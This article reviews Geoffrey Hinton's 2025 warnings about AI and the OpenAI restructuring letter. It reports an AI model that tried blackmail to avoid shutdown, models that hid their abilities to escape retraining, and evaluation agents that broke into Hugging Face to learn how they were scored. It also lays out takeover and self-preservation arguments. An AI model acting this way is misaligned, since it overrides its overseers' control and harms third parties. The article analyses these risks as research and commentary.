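# Geoffrey Hinton's public warnings about AI, January to June 2025

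## Who Hinton is and what he had said before 2025

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. His research underlies most of today's artificial intelligence. For about fifty years he worked on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units. For much of that time, most AI researchers thought the approach hopeless and tried to build AI out of logical rules. In 1986 Hinton and two colleagues popularised backpropagation, a way of working out how each connection contributed to an error and so which way to adjust it; large models still learn this way. In 2012 he and two students, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, produced AlexNet, a network that recognised objects in photographs far better than its rivals. Google bought the three men's small company at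 auction, and Hinton worked at Google for ten years, until May 2023. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

### Why he left Google

In The Diary Of CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, Hinton said he left Google mainly because of his age. He was 75, wanted to retire, and was making more mistakes when he programmed. AI safety affected only when he left, because he wanted to talk freely at a conference that *MIT Technology Review* was about to hold. Google had encouraged him to stay and work on safety in whatever way he liked, but he thought that people at a big company censor themselves anyway, because it feels wrong to damage an employer. He was not angry with Google, which he thought had behaved responsibly in holding back its early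 chatbots. Other accounts usually say he left because AI had come to frighten him. Fortune reported in April 2025 that he left "after becoming deeply concerned" about the risks, and some retellings describe his departure as a protest against the company.

Hinton gave that account two years after leaving Google, but he had said something close to it at the time. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that he told the conference he had left partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about digital intelligence. He also said he did not think Google had done anything wrong. He gave age more weight in the later account, but in neither did he describe leaving as a protest.

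### The argument that changed his mind

Hinton had long assumed that superintelligence, by which he means an AI much better than people at almost everything, was far off. He had also assumed that computer models would improve as they became more like brains. He dropped both assumptions early in 2023. He told Will Douglas Heaven of *MIT Technology Review* that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people.

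The switch came out of a project that was not going well. In his last years at Google, Hinton wanted to run language models on analog hardware, which, like the brain, computes directly with the physics of its parts and so needs little energy. (The brain runs on about 20 watts, while training a large model takes megawatts.) This required a learning algorithm that didn't use backpropagation. McAleese (2024), in *Geoffrey Hinton on the Past, Present, and Future of AI*, a digest of Hinton's talks, quotes him as saying that his algorithms worked in small networks but fell behind as the networks grew, until it struck him that "it might not be my fault" and that perhaps the digital systems were simply better.

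His explanation of why they might be better starts with the weights, the connection strengths that hold what a network has learned. Learning changes them slightly. In Hinton's example, one unit gives another 2.4 votes for switching on, and after a little learning it gives 2.5. On a digital computer the weights are exact numbers, and any machine that runs the same instructions will use them in exactly the same way. So engineers can make many copies of a network and have each copy read a different part of the internet. Each copy works out how its reading should change the weights. The copies then average these changes and all adopt the average, so each learns from what all the others have read.

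Hinton speaks of the copies averaging their weights, while McAleese says they average their gradients (the lists of proposed changes) after each training step. In the simplest case the two are equivalent. If all copies start from weights *w*, copy *i* computes the gradient *gᵢ*, and *η* is a small step size, then the average of the new weights *w − ηgᵢ* is *w* minus *η* times the average gradient. Companies already train large models this way.

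Two brains differ in their wiring and in how their neurons behave, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's brain. People share knowledge through language instead. A speaker produces a sentence, and the listener's brain tries to work out how to change its own connections so that it might have produced the same words. Hinton estimates that a sentence contains perhaps 100 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question) and that people transfer about 10 bits a second. By his figures, copies of a network exchange trillions of bits a second when they average their trillion weights. He concludes that they are "billions of times better than us at sharing information". His own figures give a ratio of a hundred billion. McAleese, who compares a few bytes a second with gigabytes, gets one billion, but the argument holds with either ratio.

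Hinton gives two further reasons why digital networks could become more intelligent than people, and not just faster at sharing what they learn. The first is that pooled copies can gain far more experience. A doctor who had seen 100 million patients would notice patterns that a doctor who had seen a thousand could not. The second is that digital networks may learn more efficiently. Hinton credits GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, with about a trillion connections against the brain's 100 trillion, yet he reckons it contains thousands of times more facts than any one person knows. Much of that comes from the amount of text it was trained on, but he suspects that some comes from backpropagation being a better learning method than whatever the brain uses. What a digital network has learned also survives hardware failure, because anyone who has stored the weights can load them onto new machines.

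The engineering half of this argument is hard to dispute, but the comparison of bit rates overstates the machines' advantage. Most of a weight update consists of tiny, overlapping changes, whereas 100 bits of speech can give a listener a result that took someone ten years to find. Pooling what many copies learn from human writing also first produces a system that knows what people collectively know. That system would not necessarily reason better than the best of them, and Hinton leaves open whether it would. In June 2025 he allowed that training on human data might keep AI from becoming much smarter than people.

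His argument also depends on the premise that these models understand what they are processing. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky deny this. In a telephone interview on the morning of the prize (Nobel Prize, *Geoffrey Hinton*, 2024), he called that school wrong and said he hoped the award would make him more credible on the point. His evidence is mostly anecdotal. PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny, which he had always treated as a landmark. He also gave GPT-4 a puzzle about a house with blue, white and yellow rooms, whose owner wants them all white in two years. Yellow paint fades to white within a year, so only the blue rooms need repainting, and GPT-4 solved it. A few such examples are a poor test of understanding in general, but they do count against the idea that the models only repeat common word sequences.

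### What he said in 2023

Hinton's first widely quoted remark on extinction came in a CBS interview published on 25 March 2023, while he was still a Google employee. According to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, when asked for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he said "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent", laughed, and added, "I think it's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." News articles often quoted the phrase without its context. He had just said that Vladimir Putin would use autonomous weapons at once if he had them, and he said he was worried about a political system that "needs everybody to be sensible". That is largely a worry about misuse, meaning harm done by people who use AI for bad ends.

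He was more definite about timing. He said that until recently he had expected "general purpose AI" in 20 to 50 years, but "now I think it may be 20 years or less". He "wouldn't completely rule" out five years. His term is close in meaning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

By early May Hinton's emphasis had moved to takeover, meaning AI systems taking control away from people, whether or not they kill anyone. He spoke at EmTech Digital, the *MIT Technology Review* conference, two days after *The New York Times* published an interview about his departure. The argument he gave there has changed little since. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, works better if it can set its own sub-goals, which are intermediate goals that help it reach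 the one it was given. An agent planning a holiday, for example, has to arrange the journey and find a hotel without someone directing each step. More control, such as over money or computing power, helps with almost any goal, so a capable agent may come to seek control although nobody gave it that aim. Hinton called it "quite conceivable" that humanity was "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence".

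"I wish I had a nice, simple solution I could push," Hinton told the audience, "but I don't". He thought stopping development might be rational, but that competition between companies and between countries ruled it out. His one hope was that, because an AI takeover would be bad for every country, rivals such as the United States and China had a reason to cooperate. *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) reported on 8 May that Hinton now ranked AI above climate change as a danger, and quoted him: "It's not at all clear what you should do".

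On 30 May 2023 Hinton signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I ..." Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories among executives, researchers and engineers. The statement contains no probability, date or policy, which is presumably why so many people who disagree about all three could sign it. Signing it took Hinton further than he had gone in March, when he would not rule out extinction. He now wanted governments to rank that risk with nuclear war.

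### The estimates of 2024

In June 2024 Hinton explained how he arrived at his estimate of the existential risk from AI, in a recorded question-and-answer session with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A report has circulated since then that he privately puts the risk above 50% and gives a lower number in public out of deference to others. The recording mostly supports this. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes the first part of his answer: "I actually think the risk [of the existential threat] is more than 50 percent." Hinton immediately added that he does not give that number because other people think the risk is lower, and that a figure that took into account the opinions of everybody he knows would be "sort of 10 to 20%".

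A second remark from the same session, quoted by McAleese, complicates this. Hinton described himself as slightly depressive and said that "we haven't got a clue, so 50% is a good number". Others think they have some clue, "and so I moderate that to 10% to 20%". On this account, the 50% expresses a lack of information, as it would for a coin of unknown bias, and it is a mistake to quote it as the result of a private calculation. The others he defers to disagree enormously. LeCun puts the risk near zero, while the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Moving one's estimate towards that of informed colleagues is reasonable, but a 10 to 20% reached this way reflects the spread of opinion in Hinton's circle at least as much as his own view of the machines.

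In December 2024, Hinton put the chance at 10 to 20% on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme. The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024), published on 27 December, described this as the chance of human extinction within three decades, as did NDTV. In both, the percentages are in Hinton's words and the thirty years in the reporter's. The headline's "shortens odds" is accurate only in comparison with an older figure. NDTV called the range an increase on an earlier estimate of 10%, but he had already moved to 10 to 20% by the time he spoke to METR, six months before the broadcast. On air, he kept the same range but leaned slightly towards a higher one. Asked whether his view had changed, he answered "Not really, 10% to 20%", and when the interviewer asked whether the odds had gone up, he said "If anything".

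His timeline had hardly moved either. On 6 December 2024, in Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he gave "a 50% chance" of AI smarter than people arriving in between five and 20 years. He then joked that because he had made that guess a year earlier, it should now be "between four and 19 years". This means a year of rapid progress had not shortened his estimate by more than the year that had passed. These figures are not exactly comparable with the CBS ones, since "general purpose AI" need not be smarter than people. He also said he wished he had worried about the threat sooner.

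Between May 2023 and the end of 2024, Hinton began to call for action. He still had no recipe for keeping control, as he said in the October telephone interview, but he wanted governments to force the big companies to spend far more of their resources on safety research, so that a company like OpenAI could not put it "on the back burner". McAleese's digest gives 10% of a company's resources as an example of what governments might require. Hinton wanted part of that effort to go into experiments on how AI systems try to escape control, while they are still less intelligent than people. In Stockholm he also called it "crazy" for companies to release the weights of large models, because anyone can then retrain the models for harmful purposes. On the *Today* programme, according to Consumers' Association of Penang's *‘Godfather of AI’ Demands Strict Regulations*, he said that only government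 regulation could make the big companies do more research on safety.

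## The WBUR, LBC and CBS interviews, January to April 2025

On 10 January 2025 Hinton appeared on *On Point*, a programme from the Boston public radio station WBUR, to discuss where he thinks AI is headed. The episode, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), ran for 47 minutes, and WBUR released a 31-minute version on 29 December. Fuller written accounts exist of his interviews with LBC, a British talk radio station, at the end of January and with the American network CBS in April.

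### How Hinton thinks a takeover would happen

Hinton spoke to LBC's Andrew Marr on 30 January. A few days earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed investors with a model that seemed to match OpenAI's while using less computing power. Hinton put the cost of DeepSeek's final training run at about $5.7 million and that of an OpenAI run at closer to $100 million, according to Université Paris 1's *‘Godfather of AI’ predicts it will take over the world* (2025), a summary that ChatGPT wrote from the full transcript.

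Hinton began his takeover argument to Marr with sub-goals, as he had in 2023. He argued that more control helps with almost any task, so a capable agent will tend to seek it. Other writers on AI risk had made the same argument years earlier, calling it "instrumental convergence".

In July Hinton added self-preservation. He told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that an agent can't finish its task if someone turns it off, and so has a reason to prevent that (transcript in Digital Watch, *Are we creating alien beings?*, 2025). "It's not an instinct," he said. "It would be figured out by them." His example was a language model that had tried to blackmail the engineer who was going to shut it down. Anthropic had designed that fictional scenario to leave its model few other ways of surviving, so the result shows what a model can do under pressure, but not how often one would do it.

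The argument shows that control is useful to an agent, but not that an agent will pursue it regardless of the drawbacks. For most tasks, seizing power would be more trouble than it was worth, and designers can train agents to respect limits. Hinton worries that the assigned goal will outweigh those limits. He was still making this case in September 2026, when Ma (2026) quoted him in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* as saying that the systems' "main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them".

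By then he had a better example than the blackmail test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Nobody had asked them to attack another company. They did it as a means to another goal, as the sub-goal argument predicts, though they showed no sign of wanting long-term control.

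An AI system seeking more control might not need force. In LBC's report of its interview, *'Godfather of AI' warns 'alien superintelligence' could replace humans*, Heren quotes Hinton comparing people to three-year-olds and AI to an adult who could get them to hand over power by promising "free candy for a week". In the same way, people might let AI systems gradually take over bank accounts, military systems and parts of the economy. Hinton asked Marr how many cases he knew of much less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones.

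The comparison correctly suggests that giving up power can feel like getting a treat. But three-year-olds did not build the adult, and they have no laws or armies with rules about who may give orders. The question about precedents has a similar weakness. In the familiar cases, such as people and animals, the less intelligent side had no say in what the more intelligent side wanted, whereas people have some say in what AI wants, through training. The lack of precedents is a reason to be careful, but it is weak evidence of how this case will turn out.

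Hinton then turned to competition between AI systems. He imagined one superintelligence that "just has a slight desire to have more copies of itself". Because the copies are digital, they inherit the desire exactly, and they compete with other systems for the same chips. Systems that get more computing power become smarter and crowd out those that get less. Natural selection can spread even a slight desire this way. If one type of system leaves 1% more copies than another in each round, then from an equal start it will outnumber the other by about 21,000 to one after 1,000 rounds. Hinton expected the winners to end up with the traits that people inherited from "small bands of warring chimpanzees", such as intense loyalty to the group and a willingness to "do in" outsiders.

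For this to happen, the systems must be able to copy themselves and acquire hardware. At present, companies decide which models run and on how many chips, and they favour the models that customers will pay for. Hinton's contest could therefore begin only after people had lost much of their control. It better explains why AI systems might become hostile after a takeover than how a takeover would begin.

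Hinton told Marr, "We don't know how to regulate them," although he thought people obviously needed to. The best he could suggest was to put "a lot of resources" into finding out how to keep AI safe, and according to the ChatGPT summary, he wanted governments to make the big companies pay for it. His reasons included recent research in which some models hid their abilities when revealing them might have led people to restrict or retrain the models.

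### Whether AI is already conscious

LBC's report opened with a different claim, that AI systems had developed consciousness. Mindplex's *AI could be already conscious, says Geoffrey Hinton* (2025) reports that Marr asked whether consciousness "has perhaps already arrived inside AI". Hinton answered "yes, I do" and added that "we're now creating beings".

He supported this with a thought experiment, which he repeated at more length in June on *The Diary of a CEO*. He asked Steven Bartlett to imagine that someone replaced one of his brain cells with a tiny device that responded to signals from neighbouring cells exactly as the old cell did (transcript, The Singju Post, 2025). Bartlett agreed that he would still be conscious. Hinton then imagined replacing the other cells too, and asked at what point Bartlett would stop being conscious. No single replacement seems able to make the difference.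 If none does, a brain made entirely of devices is conscious, so a machine can be conscious.

Philosophers have argued about versions of this for decades. One reply is that consciousness might fade gradually, just as a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed, though no single grain makes the difference. The person would still insist she was conscious, because the devices would still send the signals that produce those words. Hinton can answer that it would be very strange for someone to be so wrong about her own mind while reasoning perfectly well. The philosopher David Chalmers made roughly this argument in the 1990s.

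A more damaging objection applies even if every step of Hinton's argument is accepted. The thought experiment is about a machine that copies a particular brain cell by cell. A chatbot's units are only loosely modelled on neurons, its wiring is different, and it learned mainly from text, so no series of replacements would turn Bartlett's brain into GPT-4. The experiment therefore gives some support to the claim that a machine could be conscious, but almost none to the claim that today's machines are.

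In June Hinton gave a second argument, this one about chatbots. He began with a drunk man who says he has the subjective experience of little pink elephants. On Hinton's view, the man is saying what would have to be out in the world for his faulty perception to be correct, not describing pictures in an inner theatre. Hinton then imagined a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm. Someone puts a prism in front of the camera, and the chatbot points to the wrong place when asked to point at an object. When told about the prism, it says that the object is straight ahead but that it "had the subjective experience" of its being elsewhere. Hinton held that the chatbot would be using the phrase exactly as people do. He may be right, but a chatbot trained on human writing would learn to use the phrase properly whether or not it experienced anything, so the example persuades only someone who already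 accepts that there is nothing more to experience than Hinton's account describes.

Hinton sounded more hesitant about consciousness with Bartlett than with Marr. When Bartlett asked whether machines have the same consciousness that people think of as uniquely theirs, he said "I'm ambivalent about that at present". But Bartlett's question was narrower than Marr's, and Hinton also told Bartlett he believed current chatbots that handle both images and text have subjective experiences. He expected people to stop using the word "consciousness", which he compared to the "oomph" of a fast car, a quality that is real but explains nothing about the engine. By June 2026 he was less hesitant, telling Kantrowitz (2026), in *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, "I believe they're already conscious".

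The takeover argument doesn't need any of this. A system that pursues goals skilfully can be dangerous without experiencing anything.

### The tiger cub and the timeline

The CBS interview was Hinton's second with Brook Silva-Braga. In the first, in March 2023, Hinton had called extinction "not inconceivable". According to CBS (2025), the second aired on 26 April and was recorded earlier that month at the Toronto offices of Radical Ventures, an investment firm. Hinton had also signed an open letter against OpenAI's plan to restructure, which was published three days before the interview aired.

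CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* quotes the interview's best-known line, in which Hinton compares people to somebody with a "really cute tiger cub", who should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. He repeated the comparison with Thompson in July, adding that this cub "can already blackmail you".

The comparison makes one good point, that a creature's behaviour while it is weak is a poor guide to what it will do when it is strong. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the cub. But people know tigers are dangerous from experience with adult ones, and nobody has experience with a superintelligence. A tiger's instincts also come from evolution, while people choose how to train an AI, even if they do so clumsily. So the comparison illustrates Hinton's worry without adding evidence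 for it. It also doesn't match his own advice, because the sensible thing to do with a tiger cub is to give it up, and he doesn't think people will give up AI.

Hinton told CBS that AI had developed "even faster than I thought" and that agents were more dangerous than systems that only answer questions. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that he now expected superintelligence in 4 to 19 years, and presents this as a large change since 2023. But he had already given the same range in Stockholm the previous December, and PPC Land only paraphrases it, in an article that also gets the year of his Nobel Prize wrong. The article's direct quotation is better evidence of a change since 2023. Hinton saw "a good chance it'll be here in 10 years or less", whereas in 2023 he had told Silva-Braga 20 years or less. Even this comparison is uncertain, because Nolan, in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is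 like a cute tiger cub*, applies the ten years to AGI, which is easier to reach than superintelligence.

### What the 10 to 20% measures

On CBS, Hinton again put the chance of an AI takeover at "sort of 10% to 20%", and said this put him in the unfortunate position of agreeing with Elon Musk. He called the figure a "wild guess". He was more confident in a much weaker claim, that the chance is very likely between 1% and 99%, and said pretty much all the experts could agree on that. Not all of them do, and in June he himself mentioned people who put it below 1%.

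The range has stayed much the same since then, but the event and the period attached to it have changed.

| When | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, CBS | AI takes control from people | None given | 10 to 20% |
| June 2025, *The Diary of a CEO* | AI wipes people out | None given | 10 to 20% |
| July 2025, with Thompson | AI kills everyone | 20 years | About 20% |
| September 2026, BBC *Newsnight* | AI kills everyone | 10 years, in the claim he was responding to | 10% "not unreasonable", in paraphrase |

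The July figure came from Thompson, who asked whether 20% in the next 20 years was correct. Hinton said "More or less, yes," and confirmed that he meant a 20% chance of the tiger eating everybody. On *Newsnight* he was also responding to someone else's number. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, says that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Hinton thought 10% was not unreasonable, but said that nobody knows how to make a proper estimate. He said he had once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. A month later, Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026) gave Hinton's figure as 10 to 20% "in the coming decades".

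AI could take over without killing everyone. If takeover and extinction each have a 10 to 20% chance, then either a takeover would usually kill everyone or Hinton isn't distinguishing between them. His remarks in June suggest that he thinks the first. He told Bartlett that AI would need people for a while to run the power stations, and would then have many ways to get rid of them.

The figure also combines the chance that superintelligence arrives within the period with the chance that it takes over if it does. In December 2024 Hinton put the first at roughly 50% for the next 20 years. Together with the 20% overall risk he accepted in July, that implies a 40% chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives (0.2 ÷ 0.5). Both inputs are guesses, so the 40% is unreliable, but the implied risk once such machines exist is well above one in five.

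Hinton told Bartlett that his estimate was "just gut", and told Thompson that all such numbers are "gut feelings". He told Bartlett he didn't go higher because it is still people who build these systems, and they are "pretty ingenious", so enough research might find a way to make AI that never wants to harm anyone. Without that research, he said, AI is "going to take over", so the 10 to 20% already reflects some hope that the research he is asking for will happen and will work.

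His range is somewhat higher than the typical researcher's. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and more than a third of respondents gave at least 10%.

### The objections of LeCun and Huang

Yann LeCun, who was a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton, thinks the risk is negligible. According to Thompson, LeCun argues that language models are too limited to be very dangerous, because they learn mostly from text, cannot plan and have no model of the world. He also argues that they are unlikely to turn against people, because someone would have to design the bad intention into them. Hinton told Bartlett that LeCun expects people always to stay in control, because they will build these systems to be obedient.

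Hinton replied to Thompson that AI was improving in all of those areas. Thompson also raised *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper in which Apple researchers found that reasoning models broke down as puzzles got harder. Hinton thought people had drawn "entirely the wrong lesson" from it. He said someone who gives up on a very hard problem isn't very good at reasoning, but that doesn't mean they can't reason at all. He has had the better of this part of the dispute, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face a year later could evidently plan and coordinate.

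LeCun's point about obedience is harder to settle. The sub-goal argument addresses it directly by explaining how harmful behaviour could arise without anyone designing it, and the same break-in suggests that this does happen. But a failure of current training methods doesn't prove that better ones are impossible, and Hinton's own estimate depends on the hope that better ones are possible.

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science" and that all his predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied, as Constantin reports, that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The bus comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks 10% is too small to matter, but Huang was asking where the figure comes from. A bus's chance of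 crashing can be estimated from accident records, and there are no such records for superintelligence. Without them, Huang has no scientific basis for a figure near zero either.

Hinton's forecasting record is mixed. In 2016 he predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and he admitted to Thompson that he had been wrong by "about a factor of three". He blamed the error partly on underestimating how conservative the medical profession is. That mistake was about how quickly people would adopt AI, so it casts more doubt on his dates than on his argument about control.

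### What he asked for on CBS

Hinton told Silva-Braga that he talked mainly about takeover because people had thought it was science fiction, not because he considered it more important than other threats. He had also changed his mind about jobs, and now said he would be very worried if he worked in a call centre, or perhaps as a lawyer, journalist or accountant. He repeated his objection to releasing model weights, which he compared to fissile material. Training a big model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps most bad actors out, but once a company has released the weights, adapting them for harm might cost only a few million.

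Hinton's main request was that AI companies spend "like a third" of their compute (the computing power they use to train, run and study models) on safety research. A year earlier, he had given 10% of a company's resources as an example of what governments might require. CBS News asked the AI companies named in its report what share they were spending. All of them said safety was important, but none gave a figure.

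An auditor could measure a share of compute if companies had to open their records, but would still need a definition of safety research. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could reach a third by relabelling work it already does. Hinton has not explained why he chose a third rather than a quarter or a half, and the number is best read as "far more than now".

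He didn't expect companies to do this unprompted. He said they were lobbying for less regulation, when there was "hardly any regulation as it is", because they wanted short-term profits. The companies told CBS News that they supported regulation in general, but the network noted that they had mostly opposed the rules lawmakers had proposed. Hinton therefore wanted the public to press governments to insist on serious safety research. He considered Anthropic the company most concerned with safety, but he thought even its investors might pressure it to release products too soon.

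He seemed especially disappointed in Google, which in February had dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

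## The April 2025 letter against OpenAI's restructuring

Google had made its weapons pledge voluntarily, so nobody could stop the company from dropping it. OpenAI had written some of its promises into legal documents, and in April 2025 Hinton joined a group that asked two state attorneys general to enforce them.

### OpenAI's structure and the plan to change it

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, partly because they did not want Google, which answers to shareholders, to build AGI first. As the open letter Not For Private Gain (2025) recounts, donors gave OpenAI $130.5 million, but its leaders came to think they would need billions. In 2019 they created a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money. The company's operating agreement put the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity above any obligation to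 make a profit. Investors could earn only up to a cap, and anything beyond it belonged to the nonprofit.

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. The PBC would run the business. The nonprofit would give up control, receive shares in the PBC, and fund charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

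Hinton objected within days, in a statement for a press release from Encode, a youth-led advocacy group (Encode, 2024). Encode had filed a brief in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, supporting an injunction to block the plan. Hinton said that OpenAI had made safety promises in its charter and received tax and other benefits as a nonprofit, and that letting it "tear all of that up when it becomes inconvenient" would send a very bad message to others in the field. According to Booth's *OpenAI Wants to Go For-Profit. Experts Say Regulators Should Step In*, the judge refused the injunction in March 2025, largely because Musk's right to sue was doubtful.

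### What the letter argued

The signatories sent their 25-page letter to Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, on 17 April and made it public on 23 April, as Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* reports. A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors for neglecting its purpose, so the law gives that job to the attorney general. Both officials had clear authority because OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and holds its charitable assets in California.

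The legal argument starts from OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which give its purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and rule out private gain. Building AGI is only one way to pursue that purpose. Under a 1991 decision of the Delaware Supreme Court, *Oberly v. Kirby*, the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance it, and any action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to it is beyond the corporation's powers. The signatories argued that giving up control over how OpenAI develops AGI would be such a threat. PBC directors would have to weigh the mission against profit, and only shareholders could sue them for getting the balance wrong.

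The signatories listed six safeguards in OpenAI's 2019 structure that the plan would remove or leave in doubt. The last column of the table shows what became of each, according to the organisers, Not For Private Gain, in their *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| Safeguard | Under the December 2024 plan | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the mission | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
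| Leaders have a duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce | No | Partly, through the nonprofit's remaining powers |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit gets the excess | Reportedly no | No |
| Independent directors form a majority | Unknown | Yes |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No by default | No |
| OpenAI will stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI | Unknown | Yes, through OpenAI's charter |

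OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would receive a fair price and become one of the best-funded charities in history. The signatories replied that no price could make up for the loss of control, because the nonprofit could never buy the same influence over AGI again. They compared the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. They also doubted that OpenAI was offering anything for control, because the nonprofit already had a large financial interest in the company and the plan merely exchanged it for shares.

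The Manhattan Project comparison assumes that the nonprofit could use its control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed the letter, told Booth to think of it as "an off-switch". The board had tried something like this in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive, but it reinstated him within days after almost all the staff backed him. Formal control therefore gave the board less power than the comparison implies. The signatories partly allowed for this. They wanted the attorneys general to make sure that the board had independent members, its own staff and budget, and the will to resist management.

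The letter asked for answers to 13 questions, including who would own AGI and what had changed since May 2023, when Altman told Congress that the existing structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission. It also asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control.

The signatories conceded in a footnote that a commercial company could in principle build AGI responsibly. They objected that OpenAI had committed itself to a higher standard, had benefited from doing so, and now wanted to abandon that standard under the pressure it was meant to withstand. This makes their case narrower than a general attack on for-profit AI, and easier to defend.

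### Hinton's part in it

Hinton was one of more than 30 signatories and did not write the letter. The others included the law professor Lawrence Lessig, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, and former OpenAI employees such as Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton. Some press reports got the list wrong. SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI staff and AI experts ask Attorneys General to block for-profit* (2025) listed Yoshua Bengio, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and four anonymous current OpenAI employees, none of whom appear on the letter. These details match a June 2024 open letter about AI workers' right to raise safety concerns.

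On 28 April, Hinton wrote on X that he liked OpenAI's mission and would "like to stop them from completely gutting it" (Benzinga, 2025). He added that he had "signed on to a new letter" asking the attorneys general to halt the restructuring. Benzinga's *'Godfather Of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Backs Elon Musk* presented this as support for Musk. That description was more accurate in December, when the brief Hinton endorsed supported the injunction Musk wanted. The April letter asked public officials to act independently of Musk's lawsuit.

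Both of Hinton's statements are about OpenAI's promises, although he also criticises the profit motive in general. They are consistent with the letter's footnote and with his statement to CBS that month that he considered Anthropic, which is itself a PBC, the company most concerned with safety.

### OpenAI's reply and its change of plan

In *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, Goldman (2025) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's statement that the company's for-profit arm would be a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work", and Musk's xAI, except that those companies do not support a nonprofit. The letter's organisers responded that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed it worked at Anthropic.

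OpenAI explained its reasoning at more length on 15 May in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which answered a separate petition that California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had sent to Bonta on 9 April. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that GPT-3, released in 2020, had needed over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 two years earlier. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025 and Google $75 billion, while many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because it could not offer them ordinary shares. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI fell behind, companies without a charitable mission would control AGI. OpenAI was under financial pressure to restructure, because investors in its latest round could withdraw half of the $40 billion if it did not do so by the end of the year.

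The signatories of the April letter had already answered the argument about falling behind. They argued that OpenAI's lead helps its mission only if humanity is better off with OpenAI reaching AGI first, and they thought its record made that hard to believe. Among other things, they cited reports that OpenAI had cut safety testing short and had broken a promise to give 20% of its compute to the team working on AGI safety. The promised share was less than the third Hinton asked for on CBS. They added that if the worry was China, OpenAI could make its staff and computers available to another American company or the US government.

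They also pointed out that OpenAI had explained why investors disliked the profit cap, but not why the nonprofit had to lose control. On 5 May, OpenAI announced that it would remove the cap but that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC after all. It evidently thought it could raise the money it needed with the nonprofit still in charge.

The organisers were encouraged but not satisfied. In a second letter to the attorneys general, on 12 May, Not For Private Gain (2025) objected that "control" might mean little more than the power to choose the PBC's directors, who would still have to balance the mission against profit. If the nonprofit fired them for favouring profit, their replacements would have the same legal duty and might make the same choice. The attorneys general would also lose power, because their authority covers only the nonprofit. The organisers asked for a clause in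 the PBC's certificate of incorporation that put the mission first, and for a way to enforce it. Hinton was not one of the letter's five signatories.

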